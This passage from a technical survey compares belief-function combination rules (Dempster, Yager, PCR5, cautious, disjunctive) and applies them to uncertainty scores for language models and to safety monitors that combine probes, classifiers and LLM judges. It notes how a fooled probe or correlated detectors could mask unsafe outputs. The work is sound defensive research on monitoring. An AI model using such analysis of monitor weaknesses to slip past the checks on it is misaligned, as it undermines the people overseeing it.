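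Pichon and colleagues look for such conflicts by combining the result with copies of itself and recording how much mass reaches the empty set. They illustrate this with a ship that may be heading for any of four Italian ports. One source is an algorithm that compares the ship's movements with known routes, and the other is a human operator who rules out Genoa. The κ between the two sources is 0, which seems to justify combining them and predicting Savona. With two copies of the result the conflict is 0.06, and with five it is 0.39, high enough that a cautious analyst might not combine the sources. The conflict can only grow as copies are added, so the analyst still has to decide how strict to be.

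### Comparing several answers to one question

A monitor's sources can be features, detectors, or a model's repeated answers to the same question. Some monitors compare these repeated answers, which, unlike EUQ, can work without access to the model's internals.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is a widely used score of this type. A second language model checks whether two answers imply each other and groups those that do into clusters of meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one cluster, and "Rome" belongs to another. The score is the entropy of the clusters:

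H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summing over all clusters c

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. If all answers mean the same thing, H is 0.

Shi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, object that this score depends mostly on the number of clusters. They compare a set of answers that vary harmlessly with a set whose answers contradict each other. The harmless set has an entropy of 1.522 and the contradictory set only 0.971, which are the values for five answers split 2, 2, 1 and 3, 2. Any 3–2 split gives 0.971, whether the two clusters are nearly compatible or completely opposed.

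Their own monitor treats each answer as a source. It works with vision-language models and needs only their text output.

1. **Collect answers.** Blur the picture slightly and reword the question in ten different ways, and record the model's answer to each version.
2. **Cluster them.** Group the answers that imply each other. The clusters become the hypotheses in the frame.
3. **Measure similarity.** Convert each answer into an embedding, adjust the embeddings with a small network that takes the clusters into account, and compute how similar each pair of answers is.
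4. **Build mass functions.** For answer i, average its similarity to the members of each cluster k and scale the averages into shares pᵢₖ that sum to one. The entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum, becomes the mass on the whole frame. The clusters receive the remaining mass in proportion to their shares.
5. **Compute the belief divergence.** Average the mass functions within each cluster, then add up d_J over all pairs of clusters.
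6. **Compute the belief conflict.** Calculate κ for every two answers from different clusters. Average the values for each pair of clusters, then average over the pairs.
7. **Combine the scores.** With d as the divergence and κ̄ as the average conflict, the consistency of the answers is ½ exp(−d) + ½ exp(−κ̄). Low consistency means high uncertainty.

Suppose there are two clusters, and an answer has a share of 0.95 for its own cluster and 0.05 for the other. Its mass is then 0.68 on its own cluster, 0.04 on the other and 0.29 on the frame. Between this answer and its mirror image from the other cluster, κ is 0.46 and d_J is 0.64. If the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the mass on the frame rises to 0.72, κ falls to 0.05 and d_J to 0.17.

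Step 4 largely prevents the false conflict between identical sources. It puts all the mass of an evenly split answer on the frame, so the answer's κ with an identical answer is 0 rather than 0.5. With two clusters, the conflict between identical answers never exceeds about 0.05. However, known even odds and ignorance now have the same mass function, and being able to distinguish them was one of the main reasons for using belief functions.

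Shi and colleagues also avoid most of the faults of Dempster's rule, because they never combine the mass functions. They average κ instead of normalising it away, so no single answer can rule out a cluster, and they never divide by 1 − κ. Adding more answers does not by itself push κ̄ towards 1.

But averaging has drawbacks too. The formulas give each cluster the same weight, whatever its size, so a 9–1 split can score about the same as a 5–5 split, while their semantic entropies are 0.47 and 1. Averaging can also hide one serious contradiction among many mild differences. Five clusters form ten pairs, and if κ is 0.8 for one pair and 0.05 for the other nine, the average is only 0.125.

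It is also doubtful whether κ̄ detects contradictions as such. The second model checks only whether answers imply each other, so compatible answers can end up in separate clusters. "Cut apple" and "Process fruit", which the researchers give as an example of harmless variety, can both be true. They are still mutually exclusive in the frame, and the conflict is low only because their embeddings are similar. Conversely, answers that differ by a single "not" may have very similar embeddings, so the conflict may be low even though they contradict each other.

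### How much the conflict term contributes

Shi and colleagues tested 13 models on three benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions about pictures, MM-Vet-V2 has 218 that test a range of skills, and VQA-RAD has more than 3,500 about medical scans. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 models. It also includes results for versions of the monitor that use only one of its two scores.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Conflict only | Divergence only | Both |
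|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.657 |
| MM-Vet-V2 | 0.682 | 0.662 | 0.690 | 0.694 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.652 |

The full monitor beat semantic entropy in 37 of the 39 comparisons, but only by an average of 0.015. On LLaVA-Bench, a simple measure of how many words the answers share beat the full monitor for five of the 13 models.

Most of the gain comes from the divergence. On its own, average κ did worse than semantic entropy on two of the three benchmarks, and adding it to the divergence raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. Shi and colleagues suggest that blurring and rewording mostly produce ambiguity rather than contradiction, which would leave little for average κ to detect. If so, the benchmarks barely test the monitor's main purpose.

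The direct evidence for using the degree of conflict to measure disagreement is a handful of constructed cases. The monitor rated the pair "Cut apple" and "Wash banana" as more uncertain than "Cut apple" and "Process fruit", while all the older methods ranked the two pairs in the opposite order. A stronger test would use many real sets of answers that people had labelled as contradictory or merely varied.

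### Mass for answers that the model did not give

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues found a different weakness in semantic entropy (*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026). The full version of semantic entropy takes the model's probability for each sampled answer and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. This removes the probability of every answer that wasn't sampled, much as Dempster's rule removes the conflict.

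Their example is a question about whose coronation a march was written for. Five sampled answers form four clusters: George VI, Elizabeth II, "queen elizabeth" without a number, and Edward VIII. In one scenario, these clusters have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and other answers account for the remaining 0.2. In the second, each cluster's probability is half as large, and other answers account for 0.6. Once the four probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, both scenarios have the same semantic entropy, 1.55 bits by the formula, although the model is much less certain in the second.

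Evidential Semantic Entropy (EVSE) keeps the missing probability as mass on the whole frame. It also allows for vague answers. For example, it assigns the mass for "queen elizabeth" to a set containing Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth, because the answer doesn't specify which. EVSE then converts the masses to betting probabilities and calculates their entropy, which is 1.83 for the first scenario and 2.20 for the second.

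This can expose an error that repeated sampling misses. Falcon-40B-Instruct, a model from 2023, named Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins as the creator of Sergeant Cuff. The sampled answers all had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was 0. But they covered only about 80 per cent of the probability, and EVSE was 0.47. For a question that the model answered correctly, with "albedo", semantic entropy was also 0, but EVSE was lower, at 0.28.

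Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models on four sets of questions, sampling five answers per question. EVSE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 experiments, with an average of 0.793 compared with 0.775. The probability of unsampled answers had an AUROC of 0.756 by itself, so this literal measure of ignorance is useful even without comparing the answers. They also tried four other entropies from the theory of belief functions, which mainly measure either discord or lack of specificity. The entropy of the betting probabilities did better than all four, probably because both kinds of uncertainty lead to wrong answers.

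But an operator can't tell from that single number which kind is present, so a monitor would have to report the mass on the frame separately. The scale also depends on the sample. When all the sampled answers fall into one cluster, the frame has only two elements, that cluster and "other answers", so EVSE can't exceed 1 bit even if the sampled answers cover almost none of the probability.

EVSE requires the model's token probabilities and works only for short answers. A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model assigns a high probability to its meaning, because that probability is spread over many possible wordings. EVSE would then assign nearly all the mass to the frame, treating a well-informed paragraph as a sign of ignorance.

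## The alternative rules, compared on the same inputs

Smarandache and Dezert, in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, note that there are infinitely many possible rules for combining mass functions. Most of the well-known ones start with the same products as Dempster's rule. If m∩(A) is the total that reaches set A before normalisation, the result has the form

m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) κ, where the shares w(A) add up to 1

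These rules differ only in how they distribute the conflict κ. Dempster's rule gives each set A a share proportional to m∩(A), which is why the tumour diagnosis received all the mass in Zadeh's example.

In a milder version of that example, source 1 puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on C, and source 2 puts 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C. The conflict is 0.99, of which 0.81 comes from A against B, 0.09 from A against C, and 0.09 from C against B.

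### Moving the conflict to another set

Smets's unnormalised rule gives the whole conflict to the empty set:

m(∅) = κ and m(A) = m∩(A) for every other A

Martin describes it as giving up the assumption that the frame is complete. The drawbacks are the same as before. Calculating betting probabilities reintroduces the normalisation, and κ moves towards 1 as more sources are combined.

Lefèvre and Elouedi try to prevent the drift by mixing the unnormalised rule with Dempster's. They weight the unnormalised result by the distance d_J between the sources and Dempster's result by 1 − d_J, so the empty set receives d_J × κ. This product avoids the false alarms that d_J and κ each give alone, because d_J is zero when the sources are identical and κ is zero when one source provides no information. For sources 1 and 2 the product is 0.89, which is a reasonable warning of conflict, but the rule assigns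 all of the remaining 0.11 to C.

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance:

m(Θ) = m∩(Θ) + κ and m(A) = m∩(A) for every other A

This rule assumes that contradictory evidence tells us nothing about the answer. That is cautious, but it discards which answers the sources disagreed about. Combining sources 1 and 2 puts 0.99 on the frame and 0.01 on C. Converting this to betting probabilities gives 0.34 for C and 0.33 each for A and B, so the diagnosis that both sources rated unlikely still comes first.

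Dubois and Prade keep more of the information. They assume that both sources are right when their sets overlap, and that at least one is right when they don't. Each contradictory product therefore goes to the union of its two sets:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B, C with B ∩ C = ∅ and B ∪ C = A

The rule assigns the 0.81 from the conflict between A and B to the set {A, B}, which seems a sensible summary of the disagreement. But it creates sets that appear in neither source, and many hypotheses can produce a huge number of them.

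The fifth proportional conflict redistribution rule, PCR5, returns each contradictory product to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to their masses:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ [ m₁(A)² m₂(B) / (m₁(A) + m₂(B)) + m₂(A)² m₁(B) / (m₂(A) + m₁(B)) ], summing over all B with A ∩ B = ∅

Florea, Dezert and colleagues apply proportional conflict redistribution to these same two sources in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*. A and B have equal masses, so each gets half of the 0.81 from their conflict. The 0.09 from A against C splits nine to one, giving 0.081 to A and 0.009 to C. A's total is 0.405 + 0.081 = 0.486, and B's is the same by symmetry. C's total is 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.009 = 0.028. The rule is based on the premise that the conflict belongs to the sets involved in it, so it leaves no mass to represent doubt about the sources.

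### Changing what we assume about the sources

The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is right. It uses unions throughout, even for sets that overlap:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B, C with B ∪ C = A

No source can rule out a hypothesis on its own under this rule, but agreement between sources no longer sharpens the result. If one source has no information, the result is complete ignorance, whatever the other source reports. Pichon, Destercke and Burger remark in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion* that people seldom use such rules because the results are so indecisive.

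Averaging is simpler:

m(A) = ½ [m₁(A) + m₂(A)]

Smarandache and Dezert call the plain average Murphy's rule. In her 2000 article, Murphy also combined the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources, so that agreement between sources would still strengthen belief. That gives 0.488 to A, 0.488 to B and 0.024 to C, which is close to PCR5. In the framework of Pichon and colleagues, using the plain average amounts to believing that exactly one source is relevant and that each is equally likely to be the one, which is a strange assumption about two detectors that both usually work.

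Discounting the sources before applying Dempster's rule removes the assumption that every source is reliable. Pichon and colleagues show that giving each source a reliability of α is the same as treating it as relevant with probability α, independently of the others. The drawback is that someone has to find a value for α.

Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, drops a different assumption, that the sources are distinct. His cautious rule is easiest to understand through weights of evidence. Dempster's rule adds the weights that two sources give to a set, while the cautious rule keeps the larger one:

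Dempster: w(A) = w₁(A) + w₂(A)

Cautious: w(A) = max [w₁(A), w₂(A)]

We then turn the weights back into simple mass functions and combine them with Dempster's rule. If two sources share a piece of evidence and each also has other evidence of its own, the shared piece counts only once. But if both have separate evidence for the same set, this method keeps only the stronger piece.

The cautious rule needs every source to leave some mass on the frame, since otherwise a weight can be infinite. Sources 1 and 2 leave none, so we have to discount them first. For a source whose sets don't overlap, apart from the frame, Denœux gives a formula that in the present notation is

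w(A) = ln [1 + m(A) / m(Θ)]

After a 10 per cent discount, source 1 has masses of 0.81 on A, 0.09 on C and 0.1 on the frame, so its weights are 2.21 for A and 0.64 for C. Source 2 has weights of 2.21 for B and 0.64 for C. Dempster's rule would give C a weight of 1.28, while the cautious rule leaves it at 0.64.

| Rule | A | B | C | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
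| Unnormalised (Smets) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on the frame |
| Dubois–Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 on {A, B}, 0.09 on {A, C}, 0.09 on {B, C} |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | the same as Dubois–Prade |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | none |
| PCR5 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.028 | none |
| 10% discount, then Dempster | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.05 on the frame |
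| 10% discount, then cautious | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.06 on the frame |

If we convert the Dubois–Prade result to betting probabilities, A and B get 0.45 each and C gets 0.10, exactly as in the average. The two rules always match in this way when both sources put all their mass on single hypotheses. Each contradictory product then goes to a pair of hypotheses, and the conversion splits it in half, so every hypothesis x ends up with ½[m₁(x) + m₂(x)]. Unlike the average, the Dubois–Prade masses also show how much of each betting probability comes from conflicting evidence.

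### An alarm with two outcomes

Most alarms have a much smaller frame, meaning fewer possible conclusions. Suppose a probe assigns an answer probabilities of 0.999 for safe and 0.001 for unsafe, while a second detector assigns it 0.1 for safe and 0.9 for unsafe. The conflict is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.899.

| Rule | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Betting probability of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
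| Dempster | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Unnormalised | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 on the empty set | 0.009 |
| Yager, Dubois–Prade, disjunctive | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 on the frame | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| PCR5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 10% discount, then Dempster | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 on the frame | 0.32 |
| 10% discount, then cautious | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 on the frame | 0.48 |

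Under Dempster's rule, the second detector barely affects the result. In odds, the probe favours "safe" by 999 to 1 and the detector favours "unsafe" by 9 to 1, so combining them leaves 111 to 1 for "safe". The detector has so little effect because the probe reported 0.999 rather than, say, 0.95, not because either source vetoed an answer.

Yager's rule and the Dubois–Prade rule always give the same result on a frame of two hypotheses, because the only possible contradiction is between "safe" and "unsafe", and the union of those two is the frame. The disjunctive rule agrees with them here only because neither detector put any mass on the frame. Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2009), in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs*, give an example in which both sources do. One source puts 1/6 on the first outcome, 3/6 on the second and 2/6 on the frame, and the other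 puts 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 on the same three. Yager's rule leaves 15/36 undecided, but the disjunctive rule leaves 29/36, because it also assigns to the frame the product of one source's mass on a single outcome and the other's mass on the frame.

### Order, repetition and cost

An associative rule gives the same result in whatever order we combine the sources, which matters for a monitor that updates its verdict as each report arrives. Suppose we add a third detector to the two in the example and, like the second, it assigns 0.9 to "unsafe". The table shows the belief in "unsafe" when the probe's report comes first, when it comes last, and when we combine all three reports at once.

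| Rule | Probe first | Probe last | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Yager | 0.81 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| PCR5 (PCR6 for all together) | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Yager's rule is very sensitive to the order in which reports are combined. If the probe is combined with one detector first, the rule converts their conflict into ignorance, and the result then depends almost entirely on the remaining detector. If the two detectors, which agree, are combined first, the conflict with the probe arises in the last step, when no further report can resolve it. Le Hégarat-Mascle and colleagues explain the order dependence of the Dubois–Prade rule in the same way.

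Yager's rule and averaging are easy to fix. The program can keep the unnormalised masses for Yager's rule, or the running sum and the number of sources for averaging, and apply the last step only when a verdict is needed. For Dubois–Prade and PCR5, it has to store which sets produced each part of the conflict. PCR6, which Martin and Osswald designed for more than two sources, goes through every combination of one set from each source. Twenty sources with three masses each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

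Repetition is a separate matter from order. Suppose one report puts 0.5 on "unsafe" and 0.5 on the frame, and a faulty connection delivers it twice. The third column of the next table shows the resulting belief in "unsafe". The last column shows how much computation it takes to combine two sources when there are n hypotheses and each source spreads its mass over single hypotheses.

| Rule | Associative? | Same report twice | Cost with n hypotheses |
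|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | yes | 0.75 | n products |
| Unnormalised | yes | 0.75 | n products |
| Yager | no | 0.75 | n products |
| Dubois–Prade | no | 0.75 | about n²/2 new sets, more with further sources |
| Disjunctive | yes | 0.25 | about n²/2 new sets, more with further sources |
| Average | no | 0.50 | n sums |
| PCR5 | no | 0.75 | about n² divisions |
| 10% discount, then Dempster | yes, if we discount each source once | 0.70 | about n products |
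| Cautious | yes | 0.50 | n comparisons |

Only averaging and the cautious rule leave a repeated report unchanged. The disjunctive rule weakens it, because each copy might be the unreliable one. PCR5 handles conflict quite differently from Dempster's rule, but like Dempster's rule, it counts a repeated report as new evidence. Yager's rule and the Dubois–Prade rule do too, so none of these three helps with detectors that share a flaw.

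The rules need little computation for two outcomes, but too much to be practical for a full vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, combining two sources by the Dubois–Prade rule would create about 5 billion sets of two tokens, and PCR5 would need about 10 billion divisions. General mass functions scale even worse because n hypotheses have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, more than a million for n = 20. The cautious rule may then need a weight for almost every set.

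Substituting these rules inside EUQ would also mean that the combined evidence no longer reproduced the model's softmax probabilities. That match depends on adding weights of evidence, as Dempster's rule does, and it would be lost if we kept only the largest weight for each token or averaged the features' masses. The choice of rule matters more for monitors that combine a few separate detectors, such as a probe, a text classifier and a language model acting as judge.

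### The argument over PCR5

Tchamova and Dezert recommend PCR5 because no single source can determine its result. They test it on their own example, in which the second doctor's opinion has no effect on the result of Dempster's rule. The first doctor puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion". PCR5 assigns 0.49 to a tumour when the second doctor puts 0.8 on it, and 0.02 when the second doctor puts 0.1 on it. PCR5 also gives a result when conflict is total, and combining a source with complete ignorance leaves that source unchanged.

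But sometimes one source should determine the result. Suppose a monitor checks whether an agent deleted a file, and a direct look at the disk proves that the file is still there. A text classifier that has read only the agent's messages assigns 0.9 to "deleted". Dempster's rule correctly assigns zero to "deleted" when it combines the two. PCR5 assigns it 0.43, because it never lets one source rule out what another supports, so it can't represent learning a fact.

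The advocates' claim that PCR5 is more exact than Dempster's rule is also weaker than it sounds. In one example, Florea and colleagues object that Dempster's rule gives part of the conflict to the whole frame, although the frame was not involved in it. That is a fault only if we accept that conflict should return to the sets involved. Someone who thinks conflict casts doubt on the sources would want to assign more of it to the frame. PCR5's proportional split does not follow from any account of which source might be wrong or how likely that is.

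PCR5's result also doesn't show whether the detectors disagreed. In the two-outcome alarm, it returns 0.57 for safe and 0.43 for unsafe with nothing undecided, but two uncertain detectors that roughly agreed could produce the same figures. As with Dempster's rule, an operator who wants to know about conflict has to record κ separately.

With three or more sources, the order in which reports are combined can affect the result. In the example above, changing the order moved the belief in "unsafe" from 0.73 to 0.48, enough to change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. PCR6 avoids this by combining all the reports at once, but under the formula that Martin and colleagues give, an ignorant source can alter the result. Suppose we add a second detector to the original probe and detector, and it puts all its mass on the frame. The frame then takes part in every contradictory combination and receives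 a share of the conflict, so the belief in "unsafe" falls from 0.43 to 0.28, although the new detector has contributed no information. The inventors of PCR5 had rejected their first version, PCR1, because ignorant sources could affect its results.

### Keeping Dempster's rule and correcting the sources

Like Haenni, Denœux thinks the trouble with Dempster's rule often comes from wrong or incomplete modelling. When the conflict is large, he thinks engineers should look for its cause and revise their assumptions, because a new rule would leave the modelling error uncorrected.

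Florea and colleagues object that we often can't know how reliable a source is. An expert may face a situation that has never occurred, so there is no record from which to estimate a discount. Because nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never meet a case like Zadeh's, Florea and colleagues would use another rule from the start.

The objection is stronger for human experts than for most monitors. Engineers can run a detector on thousands of answers that people have already labelled and count how often it is wrong. Martin mentions estimating discounts from a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often a classifier mistakes each class for another. Suppose such a test shows that when the probe reports 0.999 for safe, the answer is safe only 95 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.999 with 0.95 raises the value Dempster's rule gives "unsafe" from 0.009 to 0.32. Correcting this one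 number has most of the effect that changing the rule would have had, and the test results are evidence for the correction.

A guessed discount is much less satisfactory. The belief in "unsafe" is 0.08 if we treat both detectors as 99 per cent reliable, 0.30 if we treat both as 90 per cent reliable, and 0.48 if we discount only the probe, by 10 per cent. An engineer without test data could justify almost any value in this range.

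One reason to keep Dempster's rule is that it multiplies the detectors' probabilities, which is what Bayes' rule requires when those probabilities are accurate, the detectors' errors are independent and the starting probability enters only once. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common and two such detectors each give "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, the correct combined probability is 0.988. Dempster's rule gives that figure, PCR5 gives 0.972, and averaging gives 0.9 however many more detectors also report 0.9. In simulations by Le Hégarat-Mascle and colleagues, the cautious rule was less accurate than the others when the sources were independent.

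But labelled answers come from past cases. A new kind of attack might completely fool the probe, which would still report 0.999, and no discount estimated from those cases would reflect that. Pichon and colleagues propose a procedure for when little is known about the sources. It first assumes that all of them are relevant and computes the unnormalised combination. If no single hypothesis has a plausibility above a threshold (they suggest 0.8), it adopts a weaker assumption, such as that all but one of the sources are relevant, and recomputes the combination. With two detectors, the weaker assumption leads to the disjunctive rule.

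In the alarm example, the highest plausibility under the first assumption is 0.0999, for "safe", so the procedure rejects that assumption. Under the disjunctive rule, the plausibility of "safe" is 0.9991, and the procedure stops there with 0.90 of the mass undecided. That seems right for a case that a person should review. But the test is too strict for detectors that report ordinary probabilities. For them, a hypothesis's plausibility equals its probability, so even a single detector that gave "safe" 0.7 would miss the 0.8 threshold. Such detectors need to put some mass on the frame before the procedure can distinguish conflict between detectors from one detector's indecision.

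### Which choices remain for a two-outcome alarm

For two detectors that report probabilities, the choice among these rules is mainly whether to multiply the probabilities or average them. The unnormalised rule leads to the same betting probability as Dempster's rule, which multiplies them, while Yager's rule, the Dubois–Prade rule and the disjunctive rule lead to the same one as the average. PCR5 is close to the average when the detectors clash and close to Dempster's rule when they agree.

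The size of a score matters less than this suggests, because an operator can set a different threshold for each rule. But a threshold can't change the order in which a rule ranks answers. For example, we can compare how each rule ranks two answers. The detectors give the disputed answer 0.001 and 0.9 for unsafe, and both give the second answer 0.3.

| Answer | Multiply (Dempster) | Average | PCR5 |
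|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed: 0.001 and 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Mildly suspicious: 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

An operator with time to check only one answer would choose the second under Dempster's rule and the first under the other two. Multiplying is better if the probe's extreme confidence has proved justified, while averaging is safer if the probe might have been fooled.

Averaging gives weaker protection as detectors are added, though. If one detector out of ten gives "unsafe" 0.9 and the rest give it 0.01, the average is only 0.10. The disjunctive rule gives "unsafe" a plausibility of 0.91, so an alarm based on that plausibility would go off. But the alarm would also react to harmless answers. Ten detectors that each give "unsafe" 0.05 produce a plausibility of 0.40, by the same arithmetic Gao uses to calculate how false alarms accumulate.

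The second choice is how to handle overlap between detectors, which depends on how they were built. Two probes trained on the same activations probably repeat much of each other's evidence, which favours using the cautious rule or merging them into a single source. A probe and a separate language model that reads only the text are more likely to provide independent evidence, so multiplying their odds is easier to defend.

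The last choice is whether the alarm should have a third result besides "safe" and "unsafe". A monitor can add one without any of the replacement rules, by multiplying the corrected probabilities to get a verdict and sending an answer to a person whenever the detectors are far apart. When two detectors give probabilities for only two outcomes, the distance d_J between them is the difference between their probabilities, which is 0.90 for the disputed answer and 0 for the mildly suspicious one. κ is less useful here because it is 0.42 for the second answer, even though the detectors agree exactly.

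## Tests with conflicting, corrupted or repeated evidence

The examples so far used invented masses. Researchers have also run experiments with real sources, making them contradict each other, tampering with some, or letting several repeat the same information. Most of these sources are classifiers of photographs or network traffic rather than parts of a language model, but the researchers combined them using the same rules.

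### Classifiers that combine several views

A multi-view classifier receives several descriptions of one object, such as a photograph of a bird and a written account of it. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, trained a separate network for each view and combined the outputs with Dempster's rule. Each network gives every class k an amount of evidence eₖ, which can't be negative. With K classes, the masses are

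m(k) = eₖ / S and m(Θ) = K / S, where S = K + Σ eₗ

More evidence leaves less mass on the frame. The mass on the frame after the combination is the uncertainty that the classifier reports.

If two views leave u₁ and u₂ on the frame, Dempster's rule leaves

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − κ)

The combined uncertainty u can't exceed u₁ or u₂. The products that survive include u₂ times every mass of the first view, and these add up to u₂. So 1 − κ is at least u₂, which means u is at most u₁. Swapping the views shows that u is also at most u₂. Adding a view therefore never raises the reported uncertainty, even if the new view flatly contradicts the others.

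The 2021 experiments were unlikely to expose this. Han and colleagues added random noise to the views, and a noisy view tends to supply little evidence for any class. They didn't test a view that supplies strong evidence for the wrong class.

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, objected to the falling uncertainty with an example. Two observers, one of whom can't tell red from green, watch someone draw a ball from a box. One reports red and the other green. If we don't know which of them is colour-blind, hearing both reports shouldn't make us more certain than hearing one. Xu and colleagues replaced Dempster's rule with an average of the evidence, which makes the combined uncertainty the harmonic mean of u₁ and u₂. Adding a view now raises the uncertainty if that view is more uncertain than the existing ones.

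They describe this as a rule under which conflict increases uncertainty, but it doesn't when both views are confident. Suppose there are two classes, and one view has evidence of 18 for the first while the other has 18 for the second. The average is 9 for each class, a total of 18, so the uncertainty is the same as if the views had agreed. In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace this to the formula for the mass on the frame, which uses only the total evidence and the number of classes, not how the evidence is divided between them.

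Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, discount each view according to its reliability before averaging. They measure the conflict between two views as the distance between their class probabilities multiplied by (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), so only confident disagreement counts as conflict. To get a view's reliability, they subtract its conflict with each other view from one and multiply the results. The next table applies all three methods to two views that each leave 0.1 on the frame.

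| Method | Uncertainty if the views agree | Uncertainty if they contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Averaging the evidence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Discounting, then averaging | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Dempster's rule gives more uncertainty for the contradiction than for the agreement, but still only half as much as for either view alone. Some engineers choose the rule because they expect it to penalise conflict. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* gives this reason for using it in a 2026 system, but normalisation discards the conflicting evidence and scales up the rest. That system also records the average conflict between the original views separately, so the warning isn't lost.

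### What discounting achieved

To create conflicts, Bezirganyan and colleagues replaced one view in each test sample with a view of something from another class. They measured how well the reported uncertainty separated the altered samples from unaltered ones. Their discounting networks used an exponential function to produce evidence, while the networks for the older rules used softplus, which grows more slowly. The last column shows discounting with softplus, for a fairer comparison.

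| Data | Dempster | Averaging | Discounting | Discounting with softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalTech (objects) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| HandWritten (digits) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| PIE (faces) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Scene15 (places) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On PIE, Dempster's rule had an AUROC of 0.36, so samples with a contradictory view usually received *lower* uncertainty than normal ones. Averaging did no better. Discounting corrected this only with the exponential function. With softplus throughout, discounting clearly beat Dempster's rule only on CalTech and HandWritten.

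On Scene15, no method was much better than guessing. Bezirganyan and colleagues explain that the views in that data set are already uncertain, so swapping one of them creates little confident disagreement. Any alarm based on conflict has this limit, because sources conflict only when they support different answers with some confidence.

A better warning also doesn't correct the answer. CalTech has two views, and when one was wrong, accuracy fell from about 99 per cent to between 60 and 62 per cent under every rule. With only two views, the classifier can't determine which one is wrong.

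Xu and colleagues had reported a much larger effect on accuracy. On their altered version of PIE, averaging reached 84.0 per cent and Dempster's rule 61.7. But they also trained their networks to make the views agree, so the improvement may not be due to averaging. In the later experiments, Dempster's rule did better, with 91.4 per cent against 84.4 for averaging. This is probably partly because Xu's method adds views one at a time, which gives the last view half of the total weight. When Bezirganyan and colleagues averaged all the views at once, accuracy rose to 91.7 per cent.

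Conflicting views in the training data cause further damage. Duan and colleagues altered up to 60 per cent of the samples in both training and testing. On handwritten digits, five earlier methods lost between 10 and 16 percentage points, while theirs lost 6.8. Their method gives less weight to views that are uncertain or differ from the rest. It also reduces the influence of suspicious training samples, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two steps.

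The choice of rule may hardly matter on more ordinary data. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* reports a 2026 comparison on such data, in which Murphy's averaging scored 77.7 and Dempster's rule scored 76.0 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

### Sources that never contradict each other

A test may also contain almost no conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that looked for drones with a thermal camera and an ordinary one. The conflict between the cameras did not exceed 0.00000012 in any frame of video, so discounting for conflict gave the same results as plain averaging.

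*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes tests whose design ruled out conflict between the two cameras. The only class was "drone", so each camera could support that class or leave its belief mass uncommitted, but could not supply evidence against it.

A set of safety detectors can have the same defect. If each detector looks only for signs of danger, κ will be zero even when one finds strong signs of an attack and another finds none. Conflict can arise only if some detectors can also provide evidence for "safe". But a detector that finds nothing may have failed to recognise the attack, so engineers shouldn't automatically treat that result as evidence of safety.

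### Corrupted detectors

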